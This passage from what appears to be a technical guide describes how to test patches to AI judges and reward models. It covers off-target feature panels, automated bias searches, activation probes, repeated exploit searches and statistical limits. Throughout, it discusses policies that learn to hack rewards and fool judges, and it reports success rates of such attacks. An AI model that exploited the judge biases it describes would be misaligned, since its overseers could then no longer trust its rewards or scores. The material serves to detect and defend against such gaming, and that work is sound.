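One run per evaluator isn't enough either. If half the runs with a flawed evaluator collapse, as happened with one unhardened judge described earlier, a single run will miss the problem half the time, and four runs will all miss it about 6% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues used four runs of 600 steps per setting, with a policy small enough to fit on one rented GPU.

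Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They also recommend recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward, and reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one, since reporting only the best can hide a later collapse.

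Rewording the trained model's answers and scoring them again is a useful extra check. One survey includes an experiment in which a model trained against a grader of reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain when its answers were rephrased. That part of the gain presumably came from wording.

### The off-target panel

When quality falls, a team needs a panel to identify what went wrong. The panel is a list of features that the patch was not meant to change, measured on the outputs from both evaluators. Lamparth and colleagues recommend including at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because earlier studies link these features to one another. The table shows how they measured all three in the length-penalty experiment, where length was the target and the other two were off-target.

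| Feature | Measure | Sample for each trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Average number of tokens | 4 answers to each of 50 new prompts |
| Confidence | Probability the model gives that its own answer is right | 1,000 TriviaQA questions |
| Sycophancy | Share of right answers the model changes to wrong ones under pushback | 2 attempts at each of 500 questions |

A team could also track hedging, the amount of formatting and sensitivity to answer order. It can find other features to track in the starting model's outputs. Features that correlate with the targeted one across answers to the same prompt are the most likely to change when the patch removes the targeted feature.

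A change counts if it is larger than chance would explain, or about two standard errors at the usual 95% level. The standard error has to reflect differences between training runs as well as between questions. Lamparth and colleagues resample both. They don't correct for testing several features, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten unrelated features, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, so a single weak signal is a reason to repeat the runs before doing anything else.

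The opposite mistake is to read "no significant change" as "no change". Each sycophancy figure in the length-penalty experiment had a margin of error of about six percentage points, so sycophancy could have risen by ten points under the strongest penalty.

However long the list, a clean result only supports what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel".

### Varying the conditions of the test

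Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with at least two reference policies of different lineages, such as one Llama model and one Qwen model, because they prove that the same patch can succeed with one starting model and do harm with another. A team that only trains one model can reasonably test on that model alone, but then it shouldn't recommend the patch to anyone else.

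The team should report the scale of the reward because a patch that shrinks the scores also weakens training. The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers, before and after the patch. If it changes much, the team should add a training run with the patched scores rescaled to their original standard deviation.

A team that patches an evaluator by subtracting an estimated effect needs to estimate that effect carefully. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every answer's score for one prompt doesn't affect training, but it can change the estimate from a regression across all prompts. Lamparth and colleagues therefore suggest subtracting each prompt's average score before running the regression. They also suggest building one version of the patch from human labels and another from a language model's labels, then checking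 whether both lead to the same outcome.

If quality falls, the next step is to try the patch at partial strength, such as a quarter, half and three-quarters. If any of these beats the unpatched evaluator, a weaker correction will do. If none does, tuning the patch won't help. The length-penalty experiment was a rough version of this test. It tested two strengths, and neither beat having no penalty.

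### Automated searches for new biases

Someone still has to think of the features for the panel. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, handed that job to a language model. Their method starts from a library of seven known biases and uses a large "teacher" model to look for more in a smaller judge:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it displays a bias from the library.
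2. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice.
3. Where the judge picks the wrong answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to expose more of the preferences behind the mistake.
4. The teacher reads the explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
5. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench. If the judge now makes more errors than on the original answers, the candidate joins the library and the loop starts again.

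Four rounds of this process found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source word for word. Rewriting answers to trigger the newly found biases raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

The confirmation step is weak because it counts any rise in errors, however small. If a harmless rewrite randomly flipped 60 of the verdicts on JudgeBench's 620 pairs, errors would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so nearly half of all harmless candidates would pass. These random flips would typically change the error rate by only about a percentage point, which is too little to explain the whole average rise. Many of the biases are probably real, but the number found for any one judge isn't very informative.

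Length is a further complication. Lai and colleagues tested two judges on RewardBench with the rewritten answers both at full length and cut to the length of the originals.

| Judge | Errors, original answers | Errors, rewritten | Errors, rewritten and cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

They conclude that length doesn't explain the effect, since the shortened answers still caused more errors than the originals. But shortening the answers removed roughly nine-tenths of the increase in errors. Some of that drop has other causes, because an answer that stops halfway looks worse for reasons besides its length. Still, a good part of what the search found on this dataset may be the familiar preference for longer answers.

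New discoveries slowed over the four rounds, mostly because one teacher can find only so many biases in one dataset. Other results from the same paper are evidence against the list being nearly complete. In a single round on another dataset, using all the data instead of a quarter raised the number of biases found for Mistral from 12 to 27. For Llama, three different teachers found 9, 19 and 29 biases.

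To check a patched judge for new biases, developers can run the same search on the original and patched versions, with the same teacher and data, and then test every bias found on both versions. A bias that misleads only the patched version may have been caused by the patch. A stricter confirmation step, with a paired significance test and a third dataset, would keep the list of suspected biases short enough to act on.

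Lai and colleagues also used their biases to retrain the judges. Mistral's overall error rate on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, even though its error rate on safety questions rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. Training on the same preference data without the added biases raised the safety error rate even more, to 22.9%, so the bias examples probably did not cause the increase.

A bias found this way has been shown only on fixed cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of the reward model from their length-penalty experiment, which found that 10 of 17 candidate features raised the reward model's score while a separate judge disfavoured them. One was triple spaces between words. The auditors caution that a policy might not learn to exploit such a bias, so the team should add it to the panel and measure it on optimised outputs.

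Searching the optimised outputs directly avoids this gap. A person or a language model can read batches of outputs from the two training runs and describe how they differ. Reading in batches seems to help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, comparing ten coding-agent runs at a time raised a detector's score for spotting reward hacking from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The detector still scored only 0.4 or below on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

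### Looking inside the judge

A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer, offer another way to find cases it may get wrong. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added seven kinds of irrelevant cue to answers and recorded how the judge's activations changed. One cue, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, lowered the average score a Llama judge gave from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10.

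Each kind of cue pushed the hidden state in a characteristic direction. Adding that direction to the hidden state for a clean answer moved the score as if the cue were there, and subtracting it for a biased answer returned the score to near its original level. A random change of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so the directions influence the score rather than merely accompanying the bias.

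Xu and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on these directions to predict when a cue would lower an answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, it ranked a mis-scored answer as riskier than a fairly scored one 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, given only the text, did so 62% of the time. A more complex classifier did better than the simple one on the benchmarks used in training but fell to 75% on the new ones.

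All seven cues were in the training data, so that result provides little evidence about failures nobody has listed. The hidden state's distance from its usual range is a simpler and more relevant measure, because it doesn't require a list of biases. A classifier using only this distance ranked the answers correctly 71% of the time on a test that mixed familiar and new benchmarks. But the failures in that test still came from the same seven cues, and nobody has shown that the distance would reveal other kinds.

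At 71% the measure is too weak to reject answers automatically, but it could help a team decide which of a policy's outputs to read first. Some outputs will be unusual because they are better than the rest. The team would also have to re-estimate the usual range after each patch, because a new prompt or retraining changes the hidden states. The measure can't be used with a hosted judge whose provider doesn't expose its activations.

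### Repeating the search for exploits

Teams often re-test a hardened evaluator by replaying the inputs that fooled the old one. This shows whether the patch blocks those inputs, but an evaluator can pass by learning to recognise them and little else. For example, the hardened judges in Gupta and Joshi's survey were much safer in training, yet a fresh search still found inputs that fooled them.

The better re-test searches from scratch against the patched version, then runs the same search method with the same budget against the old one. The old version is included because a stronger attacker finds more weaknesses even when nothing else has changed, as Rajan's repeated attack on SWE-bench Verified showed. Every successful input is then tried on both versions. Inputs that fool only the patched version suggest that the patch caused or enlarged a weakness, while inputs that fool both exploit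 weaknesses that existed before the patch.

A policy may not find an exploit that a search has found. In the study of judge hardening that Gupta and Joshi review, optimised inputs fooled most of the original judges almost every time. More realistic variants succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models and at most 23% of the time on those built from Qwen and Gemma models. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure helps to set priorities because it also counts how often the policy already produces the pattern. A weakness can wait if the policy never produces anything close to the pattern, unless people outside the team can submit outputs to the evaluator and have a reason to cheat.

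### Estimating what remains unseen

If a team checks 300 independent outputs and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean outputs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit is about 1%. By the rule of three, this limit is about 3/n after n clean outputs.

The rule assumes that the cases are a random sample of the outputs the evaluator will judge, that they are independent, and that the reference detects every failure. If the reference detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2%. If the 300 outputs are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and failures depend entirely on the prompt, there are only 30 independent cases and the limit is about 10%.

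Suppose a team has collected 80 failures and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/80, or 15%. This is the chance that a failure picked at random from the 80 has a type that doesn't appear among the other 79.

If those 80 failures came from 2,000 outputs, then failures of unseen types affect roughly 12 outputs in 2,000, or 0.6%. The estimate is rough, because the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16. It also depends on how finely the team sorts the failures, and it doesn't measure how serious the new types will be. The failures have to come from random sampling, not from an automated search such as Lai and colleagues', which deliberately looks for new types.

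Neither estimate holds while a policy is training against the evaluator, because both assume that future outputs will resemble past ones, and training shifts outputs toward whatever earns more reward. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a pattern that the evaluator overrates. A sample of 300 answers will almost certainly miss it. A training run of 600 steps with 256 answers each produces 153,600 answers, so the policy would produce the pattern about 15 times even if training never made it more frequent. If the pattern scores 10β higher than everything else, the formula for the ideal trained policy multiplies the pattern's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so that it appears in 69% of answers.

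The estimates become valid again once training stops. A team can freeze the final policy, draw 300 new outputs from it on independent prompts and apply the rule of three. The same method works for best-of-n selection if the model and n are fixed. The result no longer applies if training resumes.

### When the reference is wrong

All these tests depend on a reference that is better than the evaluator. In Liu and colleagues' work, the policies fooled the reference. Lamparth and colleagues ask for a reference that doesn't share the evaluator's specification. In practice, that means different training data, a different rubric and preferably a different model family. For code and mathematics, it is better still to use fresh tests or an answer key.

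Adding more judges has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together carried about as much information as two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In that study, more complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

People make different mistakes from language models, but their judgments cost much more. A team needs about 200 comparisons to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that readers prefer the new policy's answers 60% of the time rather than 50%. If readers prefer them only 55% of the time, it needs nearly 800.

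It costs less to have the reference judge grade every output and people grade a random sample from each policy. Suppose the judge rates the new policy 4 points higher than the old one, but people find that it overrates the new policy by 3 points and the old one by 1. The real gain is about 2 points. The team can also have people read the highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are most likely, as long as it leaves those grades out of the averages.

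Widespread failures can be found by reading far fewer outputs. If a strange pattern appears in a tenth of the outputs, someone who reads 30 of them has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Liu and colleagues' refusing policy showed its pattern in every output they inspected, so the failure would have been obvious from the first few.

### How much testing a patch needs

The effort should depend on what the evaluator is used for, since an error that shifts an average only slightly when measuring a model can dominate what the model learns when the evaluator is used in training. The sizes in the table are reasonable starting points, and a team with more at stake should use larger ones.

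| Use of the evaluator | Tests before release | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring finished outputs | Paired comparison on fixed cases; a fresh sample from current systems; old results rescored with the new version | Repeated scoring of fixed anchor cases |
| Choosing among n answers | The above, plus best-of-n with the real model and the real n, graded by a reference, with the off-target panel | The same test when the model or n changes |
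| Supplying a training reward | The above, plus at least four trial runs with each version, a reward-scale check and a new search for exploits | A trusted reward recorded throughout; regular reading of outputs |

A benchmark may start in the top row and move down. Once developers tune their models to a public leaderboard, they are also optimising against its evaluator, so the benchmark's maintainers should at least repeat the search for exploits after each patch.

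Before testing, the team should decide how large a loss it would accept and, for each feature on the panel, which direction of change is harmful. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds.

The team can ship the patch if the targeted error has shrunk, any loss of quality measured by the reference is within the agreed limit, and no feature on the panel has moved harmfully by more than its own limit. A small side effect is usually acceptable if quality has clearly improved, but the team should record it and watch it in the next run.

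Developers can narrow the patch if the harm is confined to one setting. Sometimes it's enough to weaken the correction or apply it only to certain requests, such as those where the user didn't ask for detail. A patch can also be good enough for measurement but unsafe for training, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier arguably was. Narrowing adds a rule that can be wrong, so the narrowed patch needs the same tests again.

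The team should withdraw the patch if quality falls at every strength, or if trial runs collapse with the new version but not with the old. Withdrawing it restores the original error, so the team has to compare the damage each version does. A judge that slightly favours long answers is probably better than one that a policy can satisfy with empty ones. If a full training run has used the patched evaluator, the team should also return to a checkpoint from before the damage and exclude the later outputs from future training data.

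Often the results will be too uncertain for any of these. In the length-penalty experiment, factual accuracy was 0.52 (interval 0.47 to 0.57) at a penalty of 4, against 0.56 without the penalty. This result is compatible with both no loss and a nine-point loss. More runs would narrow the interval. Until they are done, the cautious choice is to keep training with the old evaluator and use the patched one as a second measurement.
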